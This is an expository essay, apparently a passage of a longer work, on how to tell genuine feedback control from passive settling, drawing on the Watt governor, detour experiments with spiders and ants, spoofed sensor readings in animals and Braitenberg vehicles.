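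Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, tries to separate control from passive settling by how well the end state survives changes in the system. A ball in a valley settles passively, he writes, whereas a controlled system keeps its equilibrium when its mass, friction or stiffness changes. His own example doesn't support this, because an undisturbed spring comes to rest at the same point whatever its mass, friction and stiffness. Under a 1-newton push, halving the stiffness moves the ball's resting place from 10 cm to 20 cm, but halving the gain does the same to the cart.

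A better comparison is Joslyn's ball that stays at one point on the valley wall while the valley changes shape. Like that ball, the cart with integral action still comes to rest at its reference value when the tilt of the slope changes, as long as the motor is strong enough and the loop remains stable. The cart without integral action shifts a little with each change in tilt, although it also has a sensor, a reference value and a comparator. Joslyn's test can therefore miss a controller that works imperfectly.

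### The Watt governor

The Watt governor is harder to classify than either twin. A steam engine turns an upright spindle with two hanging arms, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise. A collar and some levers pass this movement to the throttle valve, which lets in less steam, and the engine slows. When the engine slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens.

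Nothing in this device subtracts the actual speed from a desired speed. In the simplest version, arms of length l pivoted at the centre of the spindle settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (l ω²)

where g is the strength of gravity and ω is the spindle's rate of turning. With half-metre arms, 50 turns a minute gives an angle of about 45 degrees. The speed at which the engine finally runs depends on the arms, the gearing, the levers to the valve and the load on the engine. Some later designs put an extra weight on the collar, and a heavier one gives a higher speed. So the reference value is spread over several parts, and an engineer adjusts it by changing one of them.

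The governor leaves an error just as the cart does. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open and the arms must hang lower. Under a heavy load the arms might settle at 40 degrees, with the spindle turning 48 times a minute, and under a light load at 50 degrees, with 53 turns. James Clerk Maxwell discussed this limitation in *On Governors* (1868). He called devices whose correction depends only on the present speed "moderators", and kept the word "governor" for those that keep increasing the correction for as long as the speed is wrong, which is now called integral action. Watt's governor lacks integral action, so by Maxwell's definition it is a moderator.

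The philosopher Tim van Gelder made Watt's governor famous among cognitive scientists in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He contrasted it with an imaginary computer-run governor that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, and moves it. In Watt's governor, the engine's speed affects the arms at every moment while the arms affect the speed through the valve, with no separate steps. Van Gelder concluded that Watt's governor works without representing anything. He argued that the arm angle matches the speed only once both have settled, and that while they are changing, their influence on each other is too intricate to describe as one representing the other.

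William Bechtel, another philosopher, replied in 1998 that the arm angle does represent the speed. Engineers added the arms because a turning flywheel can't open or close a valve by itself. The arms convert its speed into a height, and the linkage sets the valve according to that height. The delay that van Gelder emphasises doesn't change this, since a thermometer also lags behind a warming room and still measures its temperature.

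Bechtel has the better argument about sensing. If someone holds the arms at 45 degrees, the valve stays where it is however fast the engine runs, so the valve responds to the arms and not to the speed itself. But this doesn't show that the governor represents its target speed. If the target is 50 turns a minute and the engine is running at 40, no part's position stands for 50. Van Gelder is right that the governor has no separate comparison, but this doesn't establish his conclusion that it represents nothing.

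### Is a separate comparator necessary?

The governor passes most of the tests that the cart failed. Disconnecting the linkage stops the corrections, and changing a lever alters the gain without altering the engine. The arms need only enough force to move a valve, and the steam it admits does far more work than the arms could. The governor has a sensor and a powered response, with a nearly one-way connection between them. The balance between gravity and the outward swing of the balls serves as the comparator.

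Yin describes a similar biological case. Sensors in the wall of a neck artery respond to blood pressure and send signals to the brainstem. Neurons there have a built-in firing rate that serves as the reference value, and the difference between that rate and the incoming signal can change the heart rate. The same cells may both hold the reference value and make the comparison, so someone looking for a separate part that stores the desired pressure could miss a working controller.

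Control therefore does not require a separate comparator, but something must respond to the controlled variable and use that response to direct a force or flow from another source. If a balance of forces alone counted as a comparison, the ball would also have a comparator, because it rests where the slope's force equals the push.

A pressure cooker with a loose weight over its steam vent is a borderline case. When the pressure is high enough, the steam lifts the weight and escapes. A heavier weight raises the pressure at which this happens, so the cooker has an adjustable reference value. But the steam lifts the weight directly, and the weight serves as sensor, comparator and valve. The cooker regulates pressure well enough for cooking, but it has no separate signal to interrupt or amplify, so it has less in common with the cart than the governor does.

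## Does reaching the same end by different routes show control?

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James looked for evidence of mind in how things respond to obstacles. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round the edge. Romeo, if a wall separates him from Juliet, climbs it or finds another way to her. Air bubbles rising through water lodge under an inverted jar, whereas a live frog trapped there swims about, goes back down and comes out under the rim. James wrote that the filings follow a fixed path and reach the end only if nothing happens to block it, while Romeo has a fixed end and can vary his path indefinitely. He therefore took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means as his criterion of mentality.

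He also claimed that inorganic things reach a different end whenever their conditions change. The ball in the dish is a counterexample, and so are filings scattered around a bare magnet, because they reach it from every side. His contrast therefore depends on there being an obstacle in the way.

"Different routes" can mean three things, and Nagel's concept of plasticity covers all three. A system may follow different paths from different starts, as the ball does. It may take a new path around an obstacle. Or it may move away from its end state for a while and reach it later because of that move.

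A system can get round an obstacle without first moving away from its end state. A bubble that rises against a level glass plate stays there, but if someone tilts the plate, the bubble slides up the underside, passes the upper edge and continues to the surface. Buoyancy alone moves the bubble, and it rises the whole way. The inverted jar is harder to escape because the bubble would first have to move down.

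### Detours in animals

James discussed a frog whose brain an experimenter has removed. If acid touches its right knee, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Lewes took this as evidence that the movement had a purpose. But the acid irritates the skin until something removes it, so a reflex that brings in the other leg when irritation persists would produce the same behaviour. Unlike an iron filing drawn to a magnet, such a reflex responds when the first attempt fails, but it can work without the frog having any idea of a clean knee.

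The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler used barriers in his experiments on Tenerife, which he described in *The Mentality of Apes*, first published in German in 1917. He put a dog in a blind alley with food beyond the wire fence at its end. The dog ran out of the alley and round the fence to the food. When he dropped the food right against the wire, however, the same dog stood with its nose to the fence. The fence and the way round it were unchanged, so the nearby food apparently made it harder for the dog to turn away. Hens mostly ran back and forth, and got round when they happened to reach a place where the way was open.

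*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, can turn away from prey to take a detour without first trying the direct route. In *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) placed each spider on a platform 25 cm high, from which it could see two routes made of bent aluminium rod. A dead spider hung as a lure at the end of one route. After leaving the platform, the spider couldn't see the lure until it had climbed well along the correct route. Some of the 12 set-ups required the spider to walk away from the lure, and some required it to pass the start of the wrong route first.

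Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 spiders, all reared in the laboratory and each tested only once. Many chose neither route. Those that chose one took the correct route more often than the wrong one, and the effect was statistically significant in five of the six pairs of set-ups. Spiders on the wrong route were also more likely to give up, usually at the top of the first pole, although the lure was out of sight from both routes at that stage. This suggests that the spiders compared what they could see with something they remembered, though the experiment doesn't show what they remembered.

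In *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators* (2016), Cross and Jackson tested 15 spider species using a tower surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. Cross, Carvell and colleagues report in *Arthropod Intelligence?* (2020) that the experimenters removed the lures after each spider left the tower, and that 251 spiders still chose the correct walkway while 15 chose the wrong one. The rule about horizontal lines that Okasha describes might explain how a spider picks a route while scanning from the tower. It can't be the whole explanation, because once the lures were gone, the lines no longer showed which route had led to them, so the spider had to retain some information from the tower.

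In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019), Cross and Jackson later tested whether the spiders detour only when they need to by sometimes adding a causeway that led straight to the prey. With the causeway, 49 of 60 spiders headed straight for the prey and 11 took the winding walkway. Without it, 38 of 60 took the walkway. None of the 49 spiders shown dead leaves instead of prey took the walkway. The evidence is stronger for choosing a detour than for completing one, since only 12 of the 38 that took the walkway without the causeway reached the end within 45 minutes without doubling back.

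### Detours built into the landscape

Oil droplets can also get through a maze by the shortest path to a source of acid at one exit, as Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) found in *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*. A blog post, *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010), describes channels 1 mm wide that held an alkaline solution, with a gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at one opening and the droplet starting at the other. According to *Oil droplets can navigate complex maze* (2010), the droplet contained a weak acid, and differences in acidity around it set up flows that carried it along the gradient towards the exit.

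The spread of the acid mostly determines the droplet's route. Acid can't pass through the walls, so it spreads along the channels. Once the acidity has settled, a dead end has about the same acidity as the junction it leads from, so there is almost no gradient to draw the droplet in. Where two channels join the same pair of junctions, the total change in acidity is the same along both, so the gradient is steeper in the shorter one. If the change is 6 units, a 2 cm channel has a gradient of 3 units per centimetre and a 6 cm channel has a gradient of 1. The droplet may get farther from the exit, measured in a straight line, while the acidity around it keeps rising. If someone slid a new wall across its path, the droplet would probably press against it, like the filings, until acid had spread round by another route.

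Random jostling can produce a setback without any such gradient. Suppose a particle lies in a shallow hollow with a deeper one beyond a ridge, and molecules keep striking it as they strike the ball in the oil. The particle usually slides back, but eventually a run of kicks carries it over the ridge. The average wait grows exponentially with the height of the ridge. Suppose also that the hollows have the same shape and that the ridge stands 5 units above the shallow one and 10 above the deep one, where a unit is the jostling's typical energy. The particle then leaves the shallow hollow at about e⁵, or 148, times the rate at which it leaves the deep one, so it spends more than 99 per cent of its time in the deep one. The kicks are just as likely to push the particle away from the deep hollow as toward it, and they would be the same if there were nothing beyond the ridge.

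Engineers can also build a detour into a landscape deliberately. One simple way to steer a robot is to calculate a force that pulls it towards its goal and others that push it away from obstacles. The trouble is that these forces can cancel, leaving the robot stuck in front of an obstacle. Around 1990, Elon Rimon and Daniel Koditschek found a way to avoid this with what they called a navigation function. For a round room with round obstacles, it can take the form

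φ(q) = |q − g|² / (|q − g|^(2κ) + β(q))^(1/κ)

Here q is the robot's position and g is the goal. β is positive in open space and zero at the edge of every obstacle and at the outer wall, so φ is 0 at the goal and 1 at every edge. If κ is large enough, the goal is the only minimum, and a robot that always moves downhill on φ reaches it from almost every starting point.

The exceptions are starts that lead the robot to a saddle point behind an obstacle, where the ground falls to either side but rises ahead and behind. These starts form such a thin set that the slightest sideways nudge puts the robot back on course.

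Rimon and Koditschek extended the method to less regular shapes by mathematically stretching them into discs. Suppose a V-shaped wall has its point towards the goal and the robot starts deep inside the V. The robot has to back out of the open end, which takes it further from the goal, but φ falls the whole time.

These examples show that a detour alone is weak evidence that a system is controlling anything, because the landscape may already contain the detour. An obstacle that the designer did not anticipate and the landscape does not include is a better test. For example, if someone leaves a crate in the robot's room, simple descent on φ could leave the robot pushing against the crate's flat side. The *Portia* experiments come closer to this test than the droplets do. Evolution may have equipped the spiders for detours in general, but not for these particular rods, and they had no gradient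 to follow once the lures were gone.

A feedback controller may also fail at an unexpected obstacle. Suppose a wall stops the cart with integral action half a metre short of its reference value. With the gains used earlier, the motor first pushes with 5 newtons and the running total adds another 2 every second, so after ten seconds the cart presses on the wall with 25 newtons. It would do this even if there were a clear way round the end of the wall, because its controller has no means of finding another route. James's test would therefore group the controller with the filings, but the wall shows only that the cart can't plan. Giving the cart a false position reading would reveal that it has a controller.

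### Sorting arrays with broken cells

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) tested a system with obstacles that its rules didn't specifically address. Normally, one central procedure sorts a whole list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead made each number a "cell" that followed its own rule, as a simple model of how organs come to lie in the right order along a body. Under the "bubble" rule, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if its own number is smaller, or with its right neighbour if its own number is larger. They then broke some of the cells. Some broken cells couldn't start a swap but could be moved by others, while others couldn't move at all.

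Zhang and colleagues tracked "Sortedness", the percentage of cells whose number is larger than the one on their left, with the first cell always counted. Sortedness often fell before rising further. They called this delayed gratification and compared it with James's example, describing the arrays as temporarily moving away from their goal to get round a defect.

A four-number array with no broken cells shows how such a fall can happen:

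| Array | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

The first swap lowers Sortedness by 25 percentage points, but it also corrects one of the three wrongly ordered pairs. Every swap under the bubble rule corrects one pair, because it exchanges two neighbours that are in the wrong order and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. Broken cells can prevent swaps, but they can't cause a swap that puts a correctly ordered pair in the wrong order. The number of wrongly ordered pairs is therefore a Lyapunov function for the array, and by this measure the array never moves away from its end state.

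Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. A random walker also moves backwards at times, so they checked whether delayed gratification increased with the number of broken cells. Under the bubble rule, their index rose from 0.24 with no broken cells to 0.37 with three, which they interpreted as more backtracking in response to defects. But the index is the gain after a fall, minus the fall, divided by the fall, so it can also rise when the setbacks get smaller. For example, a fall of 10 points followed by a gain of 12.4 gives 0.24, and a fall of about 9 followed by the same gain gives 0.37.

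The final states are better evidence of whether the arrays got past the obstacles. Under the bubble rule, numbers swap only with their neighbours, so they can't cross an immovable broken cell. If each stretch between broken cells sorts itself, a randomly ordered array of 100 numbers should end with an average of about 1.90 breaks in its order with one broken cell, 3.67 with two and 5.35 with three. Zhang and colleagues found 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37. Large numbers on the wrong side had evidently piled up against the broken cell, as filings pile up against a card.

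Their "selection" rule worked better. It left averages of 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 breaks, about one for each broken cell, as expected if all the other numbers are in order. Under this rule, a cell can swap with a distant one to reach its target position. The target starts at the far left and moves one place to the right when a smaller number already occupies it. In one illustration, a 3 that can't enter the third place goes to the fourth instead. These arrays get past immovable cells because the rule includes long-distance swaps and a movable target.

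The experiments do show that local rules can make sorting more robust. When some cells were broken, arrays sorted by local rules ended with fewer errors than arrays sorted by conventional programs, even though the rules never check for broken cells. Zhang and colleagues describe the cells as "purely open-loop with no feedback". This description fits the array as a whole, because nothing measures its overall order or compares it with a sorted array, but it fits a single cell less well, since each cell keeps reading other cells' numbers and acting on the comparison. The cells do more than a ball does, but the array's convergence on a sorted order is still passive.

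A further experiment supports this reading, because its arrays settled at levels of sorting that were not the target of any cell's rule. Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that sorted upwards with cells that sorted downwards. The arrays began about 50 per cent sorted and settled at 42.5, 73.7 or 38.3 per cent, depending on which rules the arrays combined.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of unplanned obstacle. The researchers blanked out regions in Lenia, the simulation whose moving patterns hold their shape, so that nearby parts of a pattern received no information from those regions. Although nobody had designed a mechanism for avoidance, three of the four patterns they tested tended to turn away from the regions or skirt their edges, and the fourth usually died.

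Cool and colleagues traced the turning to the patterns' own dynamics. A pattern turns away from the flank that is disturbed. Each pattern is an attractor that includes the same shape at any position and heading, so a disturbed pattern can recover its shape while travelling in a new direction. Cool and colleagues suggest that preserving its shape is the pattern's more fundamental goal. The turns would also be expected if the shape is stable and the heading is not, since nothing draws the pattern back to its old course after it passes the obstacle.

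## What does feeding a system false readings reveal?

A wall can stop the powered cart and the ball alike, but a false position reading affects only the cart. Suppose the cart's sensor reads b metres too high, so that s = x + b. The motor's force is then

u = K(r − x − b)

and the cart comes to rest where this force cancels the push d:

x = r − b + d/K

With the dial at r = 0, a gain K of 10 newtons per metre and a push of 1 newton, the cart with an accurate sensor rests at 0.1 m. If the sensor starts reading 0.3 m too high, the cart moves to −0.2 m, where the reading is again 0.1 m although the cart is now twice as far from zero. The ball under the same push stays at 0.1 m because it has no sensor.

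Spoofing gives a system a false reading of its state without changing the true state. A controller responds by moving the true state off target to keep the reading on target. With integral action, the cart would go all the way to −0.3 m, where the reading is exactly zero.

A candle under a thermostat has the same effect. If the dial is set to 20 degrees and the candle warms the sensor by 5, the furnace lets the room cool to 15 and then holds it there. A strong enough candle keeps the furnace off, and the room becomes as cold as an unheated one. If the furnace is replaced with a stove that burns at a constant rate, the room settles at the temperature where it loses heat as fast as the stove supplies it. A candle under the wall thermometer then changes the reading but hardly changes the room's temperature.

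The size of the shift also shows how strong the controller is. The true state moves by G/(1 + G) of the false reading, where G is the size of the loop gain. In the shallow dish described earlier, the cart's loop gain is −30, so a false reading of 30 cm moves the cart 29 cm. With a weak controller whose loop gain is −1, the same false reading would move it only 15 cm.

### A reaction isn't yet a correction

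A simple stimulus-response system also reacts to false input. An automatic door opens for a balloon that drifts past its sensor, but opening the door does not remove the balloon. To demonstrate control, an experimenter has to show that the response changes the reading, which closes the loop, and measure how much of the false reading it cancels.

Testing a system with one false reading may not be enough to show that it is a controller. Suppose a second cart follows a simpler rule. The first time its reading passes 0.2 m, it drives 0.3 m to the left and stops. If its sensor reads 0.3 m too high and nothing is pushing it, it ends at −0.3 m, exactly where the controller would. But if the sensor reads 0.5 m too high, the controller goes to −0.5 m and the simpler cart still stops at −0.3 m. If someone then shoves both carts 5 cm along the track, only the controller comes back.

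### Ants on stilts

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* wanders until it finds food and then runs straight home. It finds its way by path integration, keeping track of the directions and distances of its outward journey. It uses the sky to tell direction. To find out how it measures distance, Matthias Wittlinger and two colleagues changed the length of ants' legs in an experiment published in 2006. *Walking on inclines* credits them with proving an old hypothesis that the ants use some kind of step counter.

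The ants learned to walk 10 m along a channel from their nest to a feeder. The experimenters caught them there, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts and cut the legs of others to stumps, then put them in a parallel channel with food in their jaws. When an ant has run as far as it expects to, it turns around and paces back and forth in search of the nest. The 25 ants with normal legs centred their search at a median of 10.20 m, the 25 on stilts at 15.30 m and the 25 on stumps at 5.75 m.

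Stilts give the ant a false reading of distance. Each stride covers more ground than the ant's distance gauge registers, so the ant runs too far before the gauge shows that it is home. Each stride reduces the ant's estimate of the distance left, and in that sense the ant is reducing an error. But it gets no signal of where the nest really is, so it can't correct for the stilts.

The size of the overshoot is harder to explain than its direction. In high-speed films, ants on stilts took strides of 14.8 mm, against 13.0 mm for normal ants. The same number of strides would carry them about 11.6 m, short of the observed 15.30 m. Since faster ants take longer strides, Wittlinger and his colleagues recalculated for ants running at 0.48 m per second and got 14.25 m. But the ants on stilts had averaged only 0.29 m per second. The prediction was closer for ants on stumps, whose 8.6 mm strides would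 carry them about 6.7 m. The following year, the team reported that predicted and observed distances agreed in a fuller analysis that allowed for body size and stepping rate.

The experimenters then returned the altered ants to the nest and tested them again after they had walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. The ants on stilts now searched at 10.55 m and those on stumps at 10.25 m. Their strides were as abnormal as before, but they had measured both journeys with legs of the same length, so the errors cancelled.

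A constant false reading reveals a controller only if it begins after the system has acquired its reference value. Suppose someone places the cart at the true zero, sees that the faulty sensor reads 0.3 m, and sets the dial to 0.3 m. Then r and b cancel in the formula, and the cart rests where it would have with a good sensor.

### Bees in tunnels

According to *Walking on inclines*, flying insects such as bees judge distance by visual flow, the apparent movement of the surroundings past the eye. A nearby wall sweeps past faster than a distant one, so an experimenter can make a flight seem longer to the insect by narrowing the space it flies through.

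Mandyam Srinivasan and his colleagues gave honeybees false readings of distance in the 1990s. They trained the bees to find food partway along a tunnel with patterned walls, then removed the food and watched where the bees searched. The bees searched nearer the entrance when the tunnel was narrower and further in when it was wider. In later work, bees that had flown about six metres through a narrow patterned tunnel came back and danced as if the food were roughly 200 metres away. When the stripes ran lengthwise, and so produced almost no image motion, the bees danced as if the food were close by.

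These bees resemble the ants. The bees sense accumulated image motion, and when they search for food they fly until it matches a remembered total. They don't correct for the food's actual position.

Bees in a tunnel also correct an error at every moment, because they steer to keep the apparent speeds of the two walls equal. In an unaltered tunnel this keeps them in the middle. In 1989 Wolfgang Kirchner and Srinivasan moved one patterned wall in the direction of flight, which slowed its apparent motion, and the bees flew closer to that wall. In a tunnel 12 cm wide, a bee flying at 30 cm per second beside a wall moving at 10 cm per second would balance the two apparent speeds 4.8 cm from the moving wall. It would leave the true centre to keep the apparent speeds equal, as the cart leaves its true zero.

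### Turtles in borrowed magnetic fields

Kenneth Lohmann and his colleagues used electric coils to surround sea turtles with the magnetic fields of distant places. The turtles swam in harnesses in a pool, so their true location never changed. In a 2001 study, the researchers exposed loggerhead hatchlings from Florida to fields from three widely separated parts of the North Atlantic. The hatchlings swam in directions that would have helped keep them, in the real places, inside the circular current system where young loggerheads grow up.

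The hatchlings had never been to sea, so they couldn't have learned these fields on a migration. They sense some feature of the local field, probably its strength and the angle of its lines, and seem to follow an inherited rule that links certain fields to certain headings. The result doesn't require them to compare the local field with a target field.

Older turtles look more like controllers. In 2004 Lohmann's team caught juvenile green turtles near their feeding grounds in Florida and exposed them to the magnetic fields found about 340 km to the north or south. Turtles exposed to the northern field swam roughly south, and those exposed to the southern field swam roughly north, as they would need to do to return if they had really been moved.

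But the experiment left the loop open because the coils produced the same field no matter how long the turtle swam, so nobody could see whether it would stop at the right place. The turtle would swim south whether it was comparing the field with the one at home or following a fixed rule to swim south wherever the field is typical of the north. Changing the coils' field gradually as the turtle swims could distinguish these explanations. If the turtle is a controller, it should stop heading south when the field matches the one at home, and turn back if the field overshoots.

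### Fish in virtual currents

Fish larvae hold their place in a current partly by watching the ground below. *Fish in the matrix* (Engert, 2013) describes how experimenters can control this visual feedback. They fix the fish's head in a gel and film its tail, or paralyse the fish and record the nerve signals that would have moved the tail. A computer works out how fast the fish is trying to swim and moves a projected pattern accordingly, so the experimenters can choose how much the pattern moves for a given effort. When they make it move less, as if the fish were weaker, a zebrafish larva swims harder within a few seconds. When they make it move more, the larva swims less hard.

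This kind of spoofing changes the scale of a reading, whereas the cart's faulty sensor added a fixed amount. Demarchi, Coraggioso and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic coding leads to adaptive stabilization in the presence of sensorimotor delays*, used it on *Danionella cerebrum*, a tiny transparent fish that swims continuously. If the simulated current moves the pattern at a rate ω₀, the fish swims at speed V and the feedback gain is α, the image motion that reaches the eye is

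ω = ω₀ − αV

The net image motion is zero when V = ω₀/α, where V is the fish's swimming speed, ω₀ is the image motion the current produces per second, and α is the image motion cancelled by each millimetre of swimming. If ω₀ is 1 radian per second and α is 0.2 radians per millimetre, the fish has to swim at 5 mm per second to keep the image still. Halving α doubles the required speed to 10 mm per second, although the current looks the same to a resting fish.

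Most of the fish adjusted their speed to ω₀/α over a range of currents and gains, provided they could swim that fast. Each set-up used about 30 fish in 30-second trials. A fish with a fixed response to the current would have kept to one speed whatever the gain, so the changes in speed show that the fish were responding to the results of their own swimming. When Demarchi and colleagues removed the feedback, the fish soon gave up.

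Delay also affected the fish's speed. Corrections lagged about 150 milliseconds behind a change in the image motion, with about 90 milliseconds due to the fish and the other 60 to the virtual-reality equipment. The fish's speed oscillated around the target about one and a half times a second. Delaying the feedback by about another half second made the oscillations slower and very regular, as one would expect from the cart when its motor acts on an old position.

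Zebrafish larvae swim in bursts, or bouts, of about 350 milliseconds. Markov, Petrucco and colleagues (2021), in *A cerebellar internal model calibrates a feedback controller involved in sensorimotor control*, altered the feedback to 100 larvae at random from one bout to the next, weakening it, delaying it or cutting it out for fractions of a second. Missing or late feedback made the bouts longer, but the tail's movement began to change only about 220 milliseconds after the feedback did. The first 220 milliseconds of a bout are therefore a fixed response, and feedback can correct only what comes after.

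Engert suggested that the brain compares the feedback from a movement with the feedback it expected. Markov and colleagues reproduced the larvae's immediate reactions with a simulated controller that predicts nothing and only adds up image motion over time. They also found that the larvae needed an intact cerebellum to adjust to a lasting change in feedback, but not to react to a sudden one. So an immediate reaction to a false reading doesn't by itself show that the fish predicts anything.

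It is also unclear how well zebrafish hold their position. Holman, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *A behavioral and modeling study of control algorithms*, let larvae swim freely 8, 32 or 56 mm above a moving pattern. At height h above a pattern moving at speed s, a fish swimming at speed v sees image motion of (s − v)/h. This is zero only when v = s, so a fish that held its average image motion at zero would match the pattern's speed at every height. The larvae swam at 1.62 times the pattern's speed at the lowest height, 0.97 times at the middle one and 0.78 times at the highest.

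These ratios cover only periods when a larva was moving in the pattern's direction at 0.5 mm per second or more. This restriction probably raises the ratios, but it wouldn't explain why they fall so steadily with height. Holman and colleagues offer a model in which the fish make little or no use of the backward image motion they see when they outrun the pattern, so they would lack a signal that they were going too fast. The larvae compensate only partially for a current, and Holman and colleagues question whether the response exists to hold position.

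### What a cue can't explain

In 1973, the philosopher Larry Wright used plankton to distinguish a behaviour's goal from its function. Some freshwater plankton change their depth over the day. Wright wrote that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experiments with artificial lights can establish, while the behaviour's function is to keep their oxygen supply constant.

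Okasha corrects the biology by noting that light is the main cue for the movement, but that the advantage of moving probably comes from something that varies with light. This is most likely the risk from predators, and unlikely to be oxygen. Wright's distinction still holds, and the correction shows why it is needed, because the plankton would follow a lamp in the same way whether the benefit was oxygen or safety. A false reading therefore shows what a system senses, but not why responding to it is beneficial.

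Plankton that swim deeper when the light gets brighter are using light as a cue, but only the distance they swim can show whether keeping the light they receive constant is a goal. If light in a lake halves with every 3 m of depth and a lamp doubles the light at the surface, plankton that keep their light constant should move 3 m deeper. Plankton that merely swim down in bright light might go much deeper or stop short.

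If the plankton control the brightness of the water around them, the lamp changes the controlled variable itself, and they sense that change correctly. The light is false only as a sign of the time of day or of danger. Whether an experimenter has spoofed a system or disturbed it therefore depends on which quantity the system is supposed to be controlling.

### What counts as the sensor?

The ants raise a related difficulty, because their legs both move them and help to measure distance. Cutting the legs short spoiled the ants' measurements and also slowed them from 0.31 to 0.14 m per second. *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants* explains that the gauge accounts for both the number of strides and their length, which varies with speed and load, so "step counter" is not quite accurate. The ants on stilts may have sensed their leg movements quite accurately, but not how far each movement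 carried them.

The ants also have a second gauge, based on visual flow, the movement of the ground across the eye. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes experiments on how this gauge works together with the stride gauge. The stride gauge is always active in a walking ant, so the experimenters switched off the visual one by covering the lower part of the ants' eyes. Visual flow contributes less than 10 per cent to a walking ant's estimate of distance, according to *Walking on inclines*, so an experimenter who altered only what the ants saw might wrongly conclude that they had no distance sensor.

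The Watt governor is even harder to interpret. The extra weight makes the engine run faster by holding the arms lower at any given speed. One could say either that the arms then give too low a reading of the speed or that the weight has raised the reference value. The cart's formula has the same ambiguity because r and b appear only as r − b, so an observer who records only positions can't tell a faulty sensor from a turned dial. Examining the cart's parts resolves the ambiguity, but the governor has no separate part that holds the reference value. In Lenia, where experimenters hid regions from the moving patterns, there isn't even a separate sensor.

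### Adding a real disturbance

In Powers's test for the controlled variable, which Marken recommends to psychologists, the experimenter begins by disturbing the true state rather than the reading. If the suspected variable moves much less than it would with nothing opposing the disturbance, the experimenter looks for the action that opposes it and the sense that guides that action. Blocking that sense should let the disturbance have its full effect.

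The first half of this test can't exclude the ball, since a slope also opposes a push. A false reading can't exclude a fixed response. Using both, separately and together, excludes more. For the cart without integral action and the ball, the results are:

| Treatment | Ball's position | Cart's position | Cart's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push of 1 newton | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Reading 0.3 m too high | 0 m | −0.3 m | 0 m |
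| Both | 0.1 m | −0.2 m | 0.1 m |

Only the false reading distinguishes the two. The push then shows that the cart is actively holding its new position and didn't just jump there once.

In a demonstration by Marken, one person moves a finger at random and another keeps a fingertip lined up with it. An onlooker can see the second person's movements as caused by the first person's, or as having the purpose of staying aligned, and can't decide between these views by watching longer.

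Spoofing could help here. Suppose the second person sees both fingers only on a screen that shows the first person's finger 3 cm too far to the right. If the second person is controlling the gap on the screen, they will hold their own fingertip 3 cm to the right of its real target and return it there after a knock to the arm. The display has to shift only one finger, because glasses that shifted both equally would leave the gap between them unchanged.

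Marken has also used the test to choose between two candidates for the sensed quantity. Two people used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down beside it. They could have been controlling either the vertical distance between the cursor and target or the angle of the line from one to the other. Moving the cursor and target further apart sideways reduces the angle that a given vertical distance makes. This weakens the feedback to a person who controls the angle, much as lowering α does for the fish, but doesn't change it for a person who controls the distance.

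Each of the two people did ten one-minute trials at separations of up to 20 cm and tracked less accurately as the separation grew. A simulated controller of the angle showed the same decline, with a squared correlation of 0.99 between its performance and theirs, compared with 0.51 for a controller of the distance. The distance model could match the decline if it ignored gaps below a threshold that grew with the separation, but this required four extra parameters. Even then, it predicted the cursor's detailed movements less well than an angle model with a little random noise added.

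This is good evidence that these two people controlled something closer to the angle than to the distance. But the angle may not be exactly what they controlled, because the experiment compared only two variables and a third might fit better.

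## Can an agent and its environment together produce goal-seeking without a stored goal?

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small machines whose simple wiring makes them look afraid, aggressive or affectionate. One has two wheels, each with its own motor, and two light sensors at the front. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor gets more light, so the right wheel turns faster than the left and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. No part of the vehicle stores the lamp's position or a direction to face.

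Suppose the sensors point 45 degrees to either side of straight ahead, and each reading varies with the cosine of the angle at which the light arrives. With the lamp 30 degrees to the left, the left sensor reads 97 per cent of its maximum and the right one 26 per cent, so the right wheel runs almost four times as fast as the left. More generally, if the lamp is at an angle φ to the left, and within 45 degrees of straight ahead, the vehicle turns left at the rate

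k sin φ

where k depends on the brightness of the light, the strength of the wiring and the length of the axle. Turning stops when the lamp is straight ahead. Driving forwards makes a lamp on one side drift further to that side, but in this model the turning outpaces the drift unless the lamp is closer than half the axle's length. Facing the lamp is therefore an attractor, and a vehicle that someone knocks off course turns back.

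Unlike the ball, the vehicle responds to a false reading. If a filter halves the left sensor's reading, the wheels match speed only when the lamp is about 18 degrees to the left, and the vehicle spirals in towards a distant lamp instead of driving straight at it. So the vehicle controls its bearing to the lamp, using a sensed signal to direct power from a battery. The axle subtracts one wheel's speed from the other's, because the vehicle turns whenever the speeds differ.

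If the wires don't cross, the same parts make the vehicle turn away from the light. *Braitenberg Vehicles as Developmental Neurosimulation* (2020) calls this version the "coward". Swapping two wires changes approach into retreat, even though the vehicle has no stored goal.

### An attractor that belongs to both

An agent and its environment form a coupled system when each continually affects the other. If a is the agent's internal state and e is the state of everything else, including the position of its body, then

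a' = A(a, S(e))
e' = E(e, M(a))

S is what the agent senses and M is what its motors do. Neither equation can be solved alone, because each depends on the other's current state.

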